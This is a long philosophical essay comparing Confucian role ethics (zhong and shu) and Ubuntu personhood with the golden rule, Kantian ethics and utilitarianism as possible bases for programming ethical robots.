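# Confucian and Ubuntu reciprocity as foundations for robot ethics

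## What does it mean to base a robot's ethics on reciprocity?

Robot ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with how robots should act towards people and how people should build and use robots. Most attempts to give robots morals have borrowed from one of two families of Western theory, either deontology (theories of duty), which tests an act against a principle, or utilitarianism, which ranks acts by the good and harm they bring to everyone affected. A smaller group of philosophers and roboticists would start from relationships instead. They think a robot's conduct should depend on its role in relation to the people around it, such as carer to a patient or tutor to a pupil. They draw mainly on Confucianism and Ubuntu. Confucianism goes back to the Chinese thinker Confucius (551–479 BC) and the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings. Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical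 ideas which hold that a person becomes a person through other persons.

In everyday use, reciprocity means returning what one has received, such as a favour. The robot proposals need a broader sense, in which what one party owes another comes from their relationship. It is much less clear how a machine could take part in this broader kind of reciprocity, or what an engineer would have to program.

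### Artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to choose its actions by moral principles, whether or not it has a mind. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) disagreed about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind, but argued that engineers can go ahead regardless, because the task is only to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. A toaster that catches fire is a matter of product safety, but a robot that works away from its owner, in situations its programmers never foresaw, has to recognize that an action might hurt someone and choose accordingly. It is also harder to define "good" for such a robot than for a chess program, which is good if it wins. For example, the robot might be able to rush to help a stranger, but doing so would make it late with its owner's tasks. Allen and colleagues leave this case open,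 and it already raises the question of how the robot is related to its owner and to the stranger.

The usual division of design methods comes from *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Top-down design begins with an ethical theory. The designer works out what information and procedures the theory requires and writes them into the program, and the machine then deduces the right action in each case. The principles can be hard constraints, which the machine may never break, or soft ones, which it may relax for the sake of another goal. In bottom-up design, the machine develops its own moral code from experience. It acts, experiences the consequences, and receives rewards for the behaviour its designer favours, much as a child does. A hybrid design starts with some general principles and adds a capacity to learn.

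Both pure methods have known weaknesses. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and a principle about consequences can be impossible to compute because the consequences of an act have no natural end. Learning avoids these problems, but humans acquire their morals by learning, and Allen and colleagues point out how unreliable that process is. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, therefore proposes a hybrid built on virtues, meaning stable traits of character. Her robot would start with certain traits and a large databank of what virtuous people have done, and would use both to work out new cases.

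One way to judge whether a design has worked is a moral version of the Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested. An examiner reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the examiner picks it out more often than chance. They recognized that acting just like a human may be too low a standard.

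### What the authors found wrong with rules and with utility

Liu uses the trolley problem to argue against the established designs. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man. Liu puts a robot in their place and tests three codes on it.

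Liu begins with the laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fiction in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever injures someone and leaving it alone lets others come to harm, so the law permits neither. In a small experiment, Alan Winfield and colleagues (2014) programmed a robot to keep other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one "human" was in danger. When two were, it wavered in almost half of the trials and saved neither. Liu takes this as proof that Asimov's laws are inadequate, which seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that rules in general are inadequate. The robot lacked a way to choose between two rescues, and an engineer can add one. Asimov later added a law that placed the protection of humanity above the protection of any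 individual. Liu thinks this does little to help, because a robot following it might have to kill the carriers of a deadly virus.

Under the Kantian code, the robot must choose only options that could serve as a universal law for all robots, and must never treat humanity merely as a means. The second requirement settles the footbridge case, since pushing the man would use him merely as a means of stopping the trolley. In the lever case, the robot again cannot decide. People have quick intuitions about which of their principles would generalise, but a robot would need either those intuitions or a vast store of data on what would follow if every robot did the same. Liu adds an objection from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens that building a Kantian robot would violate Kant's ethics. Kant's moral agents are free beings who legislate for themselves, whereas a robot obeys its programmers, and manufacturing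 a moral agent for our own purposes treats it merely as a means. These two points conflict, because a robot without freedom is not the kind of agent that Kant's principle protects, so its makers wrong nobody. The objection therefore has little force against a machine that merely acts as if it were moral.

Liu cites survey evidence against the utilitarian robot. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) found that people strongly approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of lives, but would rather own a car that protects its passengers. This finding concerns what people will buy, and a utilitarian could reply that it shows a weakness in buyers. Liu's deeper worry is that a robot would apply the principle of utility in its pure form. Human beings never do, because sentiment, self-interest and attachment to family get in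 the way, and she thinks the principle is tolerable only for that reason. A robot without these restraints would carry out a large act of destruction if its calculations favoured doing so.

In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) raise a different objection. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, they argue that rule-based theories struggle to keep up with the varied and constantly changing settings in which people use new technology. They also think these theories begin from the wrong question. In their account, Western ethics has mostly tried to define the good, while the Confucians asked how a person becomes good. A robot designer who starts from the Confucian question would also consider what kind of person the human partner is becoming through daily dealings with the machine, which is not part of Kant's test or the utilitarian sum.

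The technical arguments support a relational design less than their proponents suggest. Liu faults the Kantian robot for needing an enormous databank, but she also calls for a databank of virtuous conduct, which she admits would be daunting to assemble. She also converts the Confucian virtues into rules, and says that her critique is conceptual and leaves the algorithms aside. The objection that holds up better is that the standard codes leave out the robot's relationship to the people it affects.

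### The golden rule and its two standard difficulties

The golden rule is an obvious candidate for a principle about how one party should treat another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* describes two forms. The positive form is to treat others as one would want them to treat oneself. The negative form, sometimes called the silver rule, is not to do to others what one would not want done to oneself. In 2006, Allen and colleagues included among their open questions whether anyone could build an artificial moral agent that follows the rule.

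The old difficulty with the Golden Rule is that people want different things. In an example from Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited*, some people would want to hear the truth and others would not. A person who likes to be left alone could use the rule to justify being unfriendly. Worse, people's wants may be defective. Philosophy Now's *The Not So Golden Rule* borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Gensler, in which a masochist wants Xavier to torture him and so concludes that he should torture Xavier.

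Liu believes that the negative form works better, because people agree more about what they do not want (humiliation, theft, injury) than about what they do. It also never requires anyone to impose a personal taste on somebody else. This advantage is real but partial. Under the negative form, someone who would hate to hear a grim diagnosis has a reason to hide one from a patient who wants to know. The masochist no longer has a duty to torture Xavier, but he has no reason under the rule to refrain either. The difference between the two forms is also small. Nobody wants to be left injured in a ditch, so even the negative form, read generously, becomes a duty to help.

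A further difficulty, specific to robots, is that the machine may want nothing at all, in which case "as you would want" refers to nothing. Liu's remedy is to program in a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from most to least wanted, in which harm to human beings counts heavily against an action. The robot can then use the ranking to compare its options. But somebody has attributed the wants in this ranking to people in general and either programmed them in or had the machine learn them. The robot never imagines itself in the other's place, which is the step that gives the golden rule its point for human beings. The first difficulty also returns, because the designer must decide whose wants to enter.

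### The Confucian and the Ubuntu idea

Confucius's disciple Zengzi said that a single thread, *zhong* and *shu*, ran through the master's teaching. *Zhong* is usually translated as "loyalty", but on the reading that robot ethicists use, it means doing fully what one's role requires. *Shu*, "reciprocity", means not imposing on others what one would not want oneself, which is the golden rule in its negative form. Two related concepts are *ren*, humaneness, the central Confucian virtue, which includes helping others to become better people, and *li*, ritual propriety, the shared forms of conduct through which people carry out their roles. Many recent interpreters call this role ethics, the view that duties come from the roles a person lives in, such as parent, friend or official. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a father, who learns to be a good one from his dealings with his daughter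 rather than from books. Roles supply some of the guidance that the golden rule alone lacks, so what a doctor owes a patient need not depend on what the doctor would like to hear.

Ubuntu starts with the more basic question of what it is to be a person. Capurro (2007), in *Information Ethics for and from Africa*, quotes a saying from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa, translated as "A person is a person through other persons". The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti expressed a similar idea as "I am, because we are". On this view, people achieve personhood by degrees, through their relationships with a community. The golden rule uses an individual's wants to guide how they treat others, whereas in Ubuntu an individual's duties and privileges make sense only within the community. Ubuntu has no single code, because its practices differ from place to place and many southern Africans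 live partly by it and partly by the more individualist habits of the cities.

### What a proposal may govern

"Robot ethics" can refer to rules for three different things, so proposals that sound alike may concern different ones. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use the case of a robot instructor that is asked to help somebody cheat.

- **What the robot decides.** Does it help or refuse? This is machine ethics in the strict sense. Liu is explicit that her code binds the artificial agent and not its designers.
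- **What the robot says to people.** A robot that refuses can ask "Wouldn't that be cheating?", which points to a norm, or "Would a good instructor do that?", which points to its role. The decision is the same in both cases, and the effect on the listener may not be.
- **How people design and deploy the robot.** Should a school use a robot instructor at all, who sets its goals, and do the pupils and teachers have a say?

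Evidence about one of these carries over poorly to the others. If listeners responded well to role-based wording, that would not show that a robot could make decisions based on roles. Similarly, a sound principle for consulting a community does not determine which requests the robot should refuse.

### How the proposals came about

The work on Ubuntu is older, and it began with information and communication technology rather than robots. In February 2007, Rafael Capurro gave the keynote address on this subject at a conference on African information ethics in Pretoria. He remarked on how little African philosophy had been applied to it, noting that a standard reader of 37 contributions, 33 of them by Africans, had nothing on the topic and listed neither "information" nor "communication" in its index. His main example was privacy, which might matter less under Ubuntu than in Western countries.

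Confucian robot ethics took shape ten years later. Liu presented her principles at a conference in Hong Kong in 2017. The version that Zhu and colleagues reprint has three principles, beginning with the robot's duty to fulfil its assigned role; the 2023 chapter has seven. Zhu, Williams and Wen, at the Colorado School of Mines, published their first statement in May 2019. Their group combined philosophy with computer science and soon moved towards experiments, mostly on what robots say when they refuse. Their *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (2021) presented role ethics as a complement to rule-based frameworks, no longer simply as an alternative.

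In July 2020 Sabelo Mhlambi, a researcher at Harvard, applied Ubuntu to artificial intelligence. His paper, as the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises it, treats the harms of automated decision-making systems as violations of relational personhood. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, traces the problem to a Western view of personhood as rationality, on which the development of AI has depended. In the announcement of a talk, *The Moral Limitations of Rationality*, Mhlambi argues that rationality without the context that comes from knowing the other leads to discriminatory effects. While Liu asks which code would give a robot the right answer at the lever, Mhlambi criticises the view of personhood behind the whole enterprise. His paper is about governance, so it bears on what people build and permit.

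Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, applied the idea to social robots, the kind that people talk to and live with. He criticised existing designs for starting from the individual, such as a companion for a lonely city-dweller or a care machine for someone isolated at home. An Ubuntu robot would serve the family, the group and the community, though it might be technically the same machine, used differently. Coeckelbergh wrote as a European and acknowledged the danger of romanticising or appropriating African thought. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) has since criticised the literature from within Africa. It describes a recurring pattern in which writers list the ethical problems of AI, propose Ubuntu as the remedy, and praise care and solidarity without showing how Ubuntu would change any decision.

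## How do zhong and shu differ from the golden rule?

*Shu* appears to be the negative golden rule. In *Analects* 15.24, the disciple Zigong asks for one word to live by, and Confucius answers *shu* and then states that rule. If *shu* meant nothing more, a robot built on it would follow the same ethics as one built on the golden rule. The argument that Confucian reciprocity differs from the golden rule rests on a few other passages and on the word *zhong*, whose meaning scholars still dispute.

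### The passages

In *Analects* 5.12 Zigong says he wants to avoid imposing on others what he does not want them to impose on him. Confucius replies that Zigong has not got that far yet, so Confucius evidently didn't regard the negative rule as an easy minimum. In *Analects* 4.15 Confucius tells Zengzi only that a single thread runs through his teaching, and leaves. Zengzi then explains to the other disciples that the thread is zhong and shu.

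*Analects* 6.30 concerns *ren*, humaneness. Zigong asks whether someone who helped the multitudes would count as humane. Confucius replies that even the sage kings Yao and Shun would have found this hard. He suggests instead that people who want to establish themselves should help others do so, and that people who want to succeed should help others succeed. The method is to use one's own case as an analogy for other people's. This is the golden rule in its positive form, though the word *shu* does not appear.

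Unlike these passages, two short texts that tradition credits to Confucius's circle, the *Doctrine of the Mean* and the *Great Learning*, mention roles. In chapter 13 of the *Mean*, Confucius repeats the negative rule and then lists four things he has never managed: to serve his father as he demands that his son serve him, to meet the same standard towards his lord and towards his elder brother, and to be the first to do for his friends what he demands of them. The *Great Learning* adds the "measuring square", named after the carpenter's tool. People should not do to an inferior what they dislike in a superior, or to a superior what they dislike in an inferior. The same goes for those in front and behind, and to the right and left.

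These instructions differ in structure from the usual golden rule, in which two people swap places. Here a person stands between two others, such as his father and his son, and uses one relationship to work out how to behave in the other.

Goldin, in *The Theme of the Primacy of the Situation in Classical Chinese Philosophy*, argues that shu always took social roles into account. Otherwise it would require fathers to treat their sons as their sons treat them, which no Confucian has ever thought proper. A son deciding how to treat his father should ignore how his father treats him and ask how he would want his own son to behave. Goldin concedes that this qualification is never explicit in the *Analects*. He thinks that adjusting conduct to social role seemed so natural to Confucius and his disciples that nobody needed to state it.

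That is an argument from silence, and Lee (2022), in *The Golden Rule, Humanity, and Equality*, reads shu differently. Lee holds that the golden rule presupposes that the two parties are equals, but that Confucius connected shu with ren mainly to strengthen a ruler's duty to care for his subjects, who are not his equals. Lee argues that the rule can still work between them because it leads the ruler to set rank aside and consider the subject as a fellow human being. So Lee thinks a person who practises shu looks past rank, whereas Goldin thinks they take it into account. The *Mean* and the *Great Learning* support Goldin's reading, but only if we use them to interpret the *Analects*.

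### What zhong adds

The most influential reading of the one thread comes from Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries were the basis of the Chinese civil service examinations for almost six centuries. He explained zhong as fully realising oneself and shu as extending oneself to others. In the translator D. C. Lau's version, shu is the way to find out what another person wants, and zhong is doing one's best to act on it.

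Herbert Fingarette (1979) compared zhong to the love of God and shu to the love of one's neighbour, the two great commandments in the Gospel of Matthew. He took zhong to be fidelity to moral principle. In *Measuring Human Relations*, Lippiello (2016) objects that the Chinese rule doesn't refer to a deity, and that the devotion in zhong is to oneself in relation to others and to the Way. Fingarette's account of shu has lasted better. He held that shu requires me to imagine being you, because if I only imagined myself in your situation, I would bring my own tastes with me.

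David Nivison held that zhong governs conduct towards superiors and equals, and shu governs conduct towards inferiors and equals. Philip J. Ivanhoe took zhong to be the faithful performance of one's duties, and shu to be the sympathy that keeps a person from performing them harshly.

Suppose a steward has to collect rent from a tenant whose harvest has failed. On Lau's version of Zhu Xi, shu is how the steward learns that the tenant dreads eviction, and zhong is his effort to do something about it. On Nivison's reading, he owes zhong to the landlord above him and shu to the tenant below. On Ivanhoe's, zhong makes him collect the rent and shu makes him willing to wait. The three readings treat zhong as a matter of effort, rank and rules respectively, so they disagree about whether it can conflict with shu. It can't on Zhu Xi's reading, but the steward may face a real conflict on the other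 two.

Liu instead takes zhong to be loyalty to one's role, not to a person, and she holds that a social role is also a moral assignment. One of her examples is Ziwen (*Analects* 5.19), who showed no joy the three times he was made prime minister and no resentment the three times he was dismissed, and who always briefed his successor. Confucius called him zhong. Liu also cites 13.19, where Confucius recommends zhong in dealing with "others" in general, which counts against confining it to superiors. But she bases the idea that people should keep to their own posts on sayings that do not contain the word zhong, such as the advice in 8.14 not to meddle in the affairs of an office one does not hold.

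Sung's *Zhong in the Analects with Insights into Loyalty* poses the most serious challenge to this reading. Sung finds that about a third of the sixteen passages in the *Analects* that contain the word zhong concern speech. Zengzi examines himself daily on whether he has been zhong in planning for others (1.4). Confucius recommends giving friends zhong advice, but stopping if they will not listen (12.23). Sung concludes that zhong is a sincere concern for what is good for someone else, which shows mostly in giving advice, including unwelcome advice. Someone who talks a friend out of applying for a job because they want it themselves has failed in zhong, even if the advice turns out well and the friend never finds out. Sung likewise reads Ziwen as someone who cared about the interest of the state and hardly thought about his own standing.

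The two readings of zhong can lead to different judgments of the same robot. A robot in a hearing-aid shop might steer a customer towards a more expensive model than she needs. It would have done what its owner assigned it to do, but on Sung's reading it would have failed in zhong. Liu can reply that an adviser's role includes moral duties, such as honesty about what the customer needs. That is a fair reply, but someone must then specify those duties, because the concept of a role does not. Sung also grounds zhong in feeling for the other person, which a robot may not have. Liu's version requires only that the robot carry out its role, which is surely part of its appeal to people who build robots.

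Van Norden (2002), in *The Dao of Kongzi*, argues that someone inserted *Analects* 4.15, the passage that pairs zhong and shu, long after Confucius's death. The passage contains a form of address found nowhere else in the *Analects* and an awkward phrase apparently lifted from 15.3. In it, Confucius makes a cryptic remark about a single thread to Zengzi, an odd choice because Zengzi was a junior disciple who is called stupid elsewhere in the book. Zengzi then explains the one thread by naming two things. Van Norden adds that zhong means ordinary loyalty in the rest of the *Analects*, where nothing marks out zhong and shu as a special pair. He thinks Zhu Xi, Fingarette, Nivison and Ivanhoe all had to stretch the meaning of zhong because they treated this one passage as the key to Confucius's thought.

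If Van Norden is right, a designer can't claim that zhong and shu together sum up what Confucius taught. The evidence that he taught shu is stronger. The translator Arthur Waley accepted only books 3 to 9 of the *Analects* as authentic, which would exclude the definition in 15.24, but Zigong expresses the same thought in 5.12. An idea can also be a good basis for a robot's conduct regardless of who first wrote it down. Later Confucians treated the pair as central, so a design based on both would still be Confucian, even if it owed more to Zhu Xi than to Confucius.

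### The two rules side by side

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Goldin quotes, generalizes the Chinese rule as treating another person as you would want to be treated by anyone who stood to you as you stand to that person. A student, for example, would treat her teacher as she would want her own student to treat her. This wording still depends on what she would want. A stronger version, which contrasts most sharply with the golden rule, replaces her wants with what a teacher may rightly expect from a student.

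Take a father whose fifteen-year-old daughter wants to stay out until midnight. He thinks she should be home by ten.

| | Plain rule | Role-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| The father's question | What would I want in her place? | What may a daughter expect from her father? |
| What he needs to know | Her wants, or his own at fifteen | What fathers owe their daughters |
| His likely answer | Midnight | An hour that is safe for her, and a reason for it |
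| Main risk | Her wants may be unwise | Custom may be unfair to daughters |

The plain rule in the table is already more favorable to the father than the crude one Goldin warns against. Under the crude rule, he would have to treat his daughter exactly as he wants her to treat him, so he couldn't set her a curfew, because he doesn't want her to set one for him.

The role-based rule seems more sensible than the plain rule, but it is harder to apply with the measuring square than the table suggests. The father is supposed to recall what he disliked in his own father and spare his daughter the same. He disliked both being shouted at and having a curfew. If every dislike counts, he must drop the curfew, which is the same result the plain rule gave. To keep the curfew and stop the shouting, he must separate what he merely disliked from what he could fairly hold against his father *as a father*,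 and he can do that only if he already has some idea of what a good father does.

*The Doctrine of the Mean* gives some support for this stronger standard. Confucius speaks there of what he demands from his son, and James Legge's older English translation has "require". People may want many things from their sons that they have no right to require. The daughter can use the same passage. If she is running late, she can ask what she would require of a daughter of her own, and the answer is presumably a phone call. She has no daughter, so she has to imagine one, much as someone following the golden rule has to imagine another person's life.

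In the role ethics that Zhu and colleagues describe, the standard for fathers comes from the *li* of a particular culture, which people learn by watching how others behave, reflecting on it, and trying it out in their own dealings. A father in another city or century would therefore apply the same rule and reach a different hour.

### Do people's dislikes agree more than their desires?

Liu offers no survey or experiment to show that people agree more about what they don't want than about what they want, and her examples make the claim look stronger than it is. One example is being mistreated in any way, which nobody wants because "mistreated" already means treated badly. The others, such as theft and humiliation, are severe, and people agree about severe things whether they are stated negatively or positively. Almost everyone wants to be safe and to keep what they own, for example.

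This agreement disappears with milder things. Some old people hate being helped into a coat, while others hate being left to struggle with it. Disliking something generally means wanting its absence, so restating a desire as a dislike can't by itself make people more alike. Zhu Xi saw no such contrast between desires and dislikes. Lippiello quotes his comment on the measuring square, in which he assumes that what his own heart *wishes* corresponds to what others wish. That assumption about desires is at least as bold as Liu's claim.

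The history of the rule doesn't support a sharp division between positive and negative forms either. Plaks (2015), in *Shining Ideal and Uncertain Reality*, surveyed versions from many traditions and found that most move freely between the two. Early Christian writers recast the positive rule of the Gospels as a prohibition, and the Confucian thinker Mencius urged people to work hard at shu as the nearest way to ren. Plaks also reports that admirers of the positive form think it asks more of people, while critics think it lets people impose their own values on others. The negative form can be read as a mere agreement not to interfere, or as an open-ended respect for the inviolability of other people. David Lyle Jeffrey thinks the wording matters more than this history suggests, and that the positive rule of Jesus and the negative rule of Confucius shape conduct differently but complement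 each other.

One argument for the negative form still holds, and it concerns mistakes more than agreement. Someone unsure what another person would dislike can follow a prohibition by holding back, but the positive rule requires them to act on a guess, and a wrong guess means doing something to a person who did not want it. A designer might reasonably prefer errors of omission in a strong, fast machine that works among strangers. Such errors are not obviously safer in a robot that cares for someone, because a carer that never imposes anything may also never check whether a silent patient has fallen. The father, too, could satisfy a purely negative rule by leaving his daughter alone.

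In Liu's reading of zhong, the role supplies the duties to act that negative shu leaves out, such as checking on the patient or staying up until the daughter is home. The safety Liu attributes to negative shu therefore depends on a good account of that role.

### What a careful golden rule already contains

Harry Gensler, the golden rule's best-known recent defender, gives a more careful version than the simple one used so far. In *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013), he asks people to treat others only as they would consent to being treated in the same situation. "The same situation" includes everything about the other person's position, such as age, knowledge, tastes and roles. The consent is the agent's own, given now after thinking the case through, rather than whatever the other person happens to want at the time.

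The father can pass this test and keep his curfew. He asks whether he is now willing for someone to have set him a curfew when he was fifteen and knew as little about the night buses as his daughter does, rather than what he would have wanted at that age. Most adults would accept the curfew, though probably not the shouting. Gensler's rule gives the same verdict as the role-based rule without appealing to Confucius.

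Goldin's qualification, that people consider what they would want in the other's social position, doesn't separate shu from every golden rule, because Western writers recognized it too. Plaks quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who independently arrived at half of the measuring square when he wrote about the treatment of slaves: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters."

Gensler's golden rule and a strict role ethics still differ over what decides how someone should be treated. For Gensler, it is the agent's own consistent consent. In a strict role ethics, it is what the role entitles people to, whether or not anyone would consent to it. The two usually agree, but they give different answers when the role itself is unjust. Suppose it is the custom in some village that daughters leave school at fourteen to look after younger children. A father who asks only what a daughter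 there may expect will find nothing wrong, but if he asks whether he would consent to the same treatment in her position, he may well find that he would not. Goldin gives a milder case, an ancient Chinese father who is intolerant of his son's behaviour. He might be unjust by modern standards and still have observed shu. Seneca's advice has the same limit, since a master could follow it faithfully and go on owning slaves.

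A Confucian can answer that roles must be judged by ren, and that a father who holds his daughter back has not helped her to establish herself, as Analects 6.30 requires. I think this is the right answer, and presumably the one most modern Confucians would want to give, but it brings zhong and shu even closer to the golden rule. Under 6.30, the father has to reason from his own wish to get on in life to his daughter's, so the golden rule again serves as a check on his role.

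The *Analects* also contains a warning against relying on roles alone. In a story that Goldin retells, the disciples Zilu and Ran You each ask whether they should put something into practice as soon as they hear it. Confucius tells Zilu to think of his father and elder brother first, but tells Ran You to go ahead. When a third disciple asks why, he explains that Ran You hangs back and Zilu has the eagerness of two men. Both were his students, so if Confucius had followed only a rule about what students may expect from a teacher, he would have given them the same advice.

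A machine with no wants cannot apply Gensler's test, which requires an agent that can consent to things. The role-based rule is easier to give a robot, because designers can program a list of what patients may expect from a carer without the machine wanting anything. But a person who follows Gensler's test can use it to notice that a role is unfair, and a robot that works from the list has no way to notice this unless its designers add one.

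## What kind of reciprocity is Ubuntu?

In the curfew example, the father and daughter were already persons, and the only question was how one should treat the other. Ubuntu holds that they become persons through each other and through everyone else they live among. This is a stronger claim than anything in the golden rule, and philosophers disagree about how literally to take it.

### The two sayings

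Speakers of Nguni languages say *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, and speakers of Sotho-Tswana say *motho ke motho ka batho babang*: a person is a person through other persons. Metz (2011), the best-known advocate of Ubuntu as a moral theory, reads this mainly as an instruction to become a real person through communal relationships. In these languages "person" is a term of value, and someone can be more or less of a person. In English, the maxim sounds more like a remark about how people need others to survive infancy and learn to talk. Archbishop Desmond Tutu explained that saying people have ubuntu is high praise. People who are hostile or indifferent to others may be told that they are not persons, or that they are animals.

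Mbiti's full sentence is "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am". *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* reports that he called it the cardinal point in the African view of man. His sentence is about existing, while Metz reads the Nguni maxim as being about becoming better. Someone could accept that they owe their existence to a community without believing that they might fail to become a person.

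### Personhood by degrees

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti combined the two ideas in a 1984 essay. He began from Mbiti's sentence and concluded that the community, rather than a fixed quality such as reason or memory, makes someone a person. Personhood is then something people can fail to achieve. Adeate distinguishes two stages in Menkiti's account. First, the community takes the child in through upbringing and ritual. Then the growing individual carries out the obligations of his or her "stations", and becomes a person to the extent that he or she fulfils them. These stations are roles, so Menkiti is close to the Confucians here. But a Confucian might call a man who neglects his father a bad son, while Menkiti would also call him less of a person.

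The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this went too far. In *Person and community in African thought*, Gyekye (2002) grants that nobody chooses to enter a community, and that the community supplies the goals and values from which people choose. He quotes a saying of the Akan, the largest group of peoples in Ghana, that a person is not a palm tree, complete in itself. But he holds that relationships make up only part of a person. Being social is only one part of human nature, so the community has no authority to settle everything about people's lives. Menkiti had cited the English use of "it" for a baby as evidence that a baby is not yet a person. Gyekye replies that Akan uses one pronoun for a baby, an old man and a dog, so by the same reasoning the old man would not be a person either.

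Gyekye's worry was partly political. The first leaders of independent Ghana and Senegal, Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor, had justified socialism by appealing to African communal tradition, and Gyekye thought their version of that tradition left no room for individual rights. In his own moderate version, people can question and even reject the values they grew up with.

Kwasi Wiredu, also from Ghana, sided with Menkiti. In an interview with Eze and Metz, in *Emergent Issues in African Philosophy*, he argued that every society has words for good and bad people, and that calling a bad man "not a person" is no more authoritarian than calling him bad. The content of a society's rules is what could make it authoritarian. The Akan word *onipa* means both a human being and a person in the full sense, and Wiredu thinks listeners can tell from context which is meant. As an example of the second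 sense, he cited Zambian president Kenneth Kaunda's praise of Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person".

Wiredu and Gyekye disagree less than they appear to. Both hold that people have moral standing, which means being owed moral consideration for one's own sake, however well or badly they have lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* explains that for Wiredu every human being has an *okra*, a life principle that comes from God, so even an adult who does nothing for anybody keeps basic dignity and unconditional rights. In the same encyclopedia's *African Ethics*, Gyekye agrees that someone whom others judge "not a person" keeps these rights. The two philosophers differ over whether "personhood" should name what everyone has or what some people achieve.

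Wiredu and Gyekye also interpret the same customs differently. The Akan hold no funeral for an infant. Wiredu explains that the child had not yet attained personhood, while Gyekye thinks the size of any funeral simply follows social status. The custom fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

Wiredu grants everyone basic rights, but on his account higher degrees of personhood bring further rights and privileges, and reaching them requires marriage and children. A childless man who is honest and generous would therefore fall short through no moral fault. Gyekye objects that height, sex or marital status cannot decide anyone's moral worth, and he seems right, at least about this requirement.

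The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose places less emphasis on a scale of achievement. In *African Philosophy through Ubuntu* (1999), he divides the word into *ubu-*, being in general, and *-ntu*, the particular form that being takes, and treats the two as aspects of a single unending process. People affirm their own humanity by recognising the humanity of others and treating them humanely on that basis. Ramose's account explains why the "through" in the maxim matters, but gives little help to someone who has to choose between two people.

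### Metz's principle

A South African commentator complained that the meaning of ubuntu in a court of law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". In reply, Metz divides communal relationships into two parts, identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and coordinate their behaviour to reach shared ends. They show solidarity when they help one another, with sympathy and for the other's sake.

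Identity and solidarity can exist without each other. Metz suggests that workers and managers in a firm may identify with each other without much solidarity, while someone who helps a stranger anonymously shows solidarity without identity. Together, the two make up what English speakers would call friendship in a broad sense. On his theory, an act is wrong to the extent that it fails to respect friendship or people's capacity for it. For example, a man who lies to a friend to get a loan sets himself apart from her, uses her for an end she doesn't share, and puts his own interest ahead of hers.

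Metz treats friendly relationships as a standard for judging a community's norms, so his view does not require people to do whatever the group wants. In the village where daughters leave school at fourteen, the custom fails this standard if it subordinates the girls to everyone else's convenience, however many people approve of it.

For Metz, respecting friendship means *honouring* it. People should be as friendly as they can themselves, and encourage friendliness in others without using very unfriendly means. He rejects the goal of producing as much friendship as possible because it would allow a doctor to kill one healthy patient and give her organs to three others, provided that more friendly relationships resulted in the long run. Honouring friendship rules this out, since killing the patient is about as unfriendly as an act can be.

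Oyowe observes that Metz needs this restriction because friendly relationships alone could sometimes justify sacrificing a person's freedom. This raises the suspicion that the restriction provides most of the protection for individuals and the value of community rather little. Metz answers that both have the same source. Human beings have dignity because they are capable of community, and violating their rights degrades that capacity.

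Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, accepts that Metz clearly explains what ubuntu is, but doubts that this one value accounts for everything right and wrong, and questions in what sense the theory is African. Metz had already conceded some of this. He offers the principle as one attractive way to unify ideas common south of the Sahara, and doesn't claim that anyone held it before him.

### Exchange, role reversal and belonging

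*Letsema* is a South African practice in which the able-bodied people of a district go from farm to farm to help bring in the harvest. A villager might join in as an exchange, expecting her neighbours to clear her own field next week. Once they have, nobody owes anything and everyone is the same as before. She might instead apply the golden rule and reason that, in a neighbour's place, she would want the help. She can reason this way alone, and about people she will never meet.

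Ubuntu gives her a different reason to take part, which is that working together helps make the villagers a "we" and each of them a person. If she stays at home and sends money for hired labour, she has satisfied the golden rule and may even have been generous, but on Metz's account she has shown solidarity with the other villagers without sharing an identity with them.

Real communities do keep track of who contributes, however. According to *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, everyone in an Akan community notices who is missing from road building and funerals, and rebukes those who are repeatedly reluctant to help. Wiredu (2005), in *Reflections on Cultural Diversity*, says that a person in a large kinship group has many obligations but just as many rights, because each relative has matching obligations in return. This is close to exchange, although the help need not come back from the person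 who received it.

Wiredu's example of a drinker shows more clearly when people stop weighing what someone gives against what he receives. When a man starts to drink too much, people criticise him. Once he has become an addict, they stop criticising him and try to help him regain his personhood. Partners in an exchange would have abandoned him by then, since he has nothing left to offer.

### The Akan golden rule

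African ethics also contains the reversal test, and Wiredu makes it the basis of all morality. He calls it "sympathetic impartiality" (Agada, 2023). The encyclopedia article *Philosophy, Moral* gives two proverbs expressing it. The Yoruba of Nigeria advise anyone who breaks a stick in the forest to consider how it would feel to be the stick. The Akan say that, to a callous person, sticking something into another's flesh might as well be sticking it into wood.

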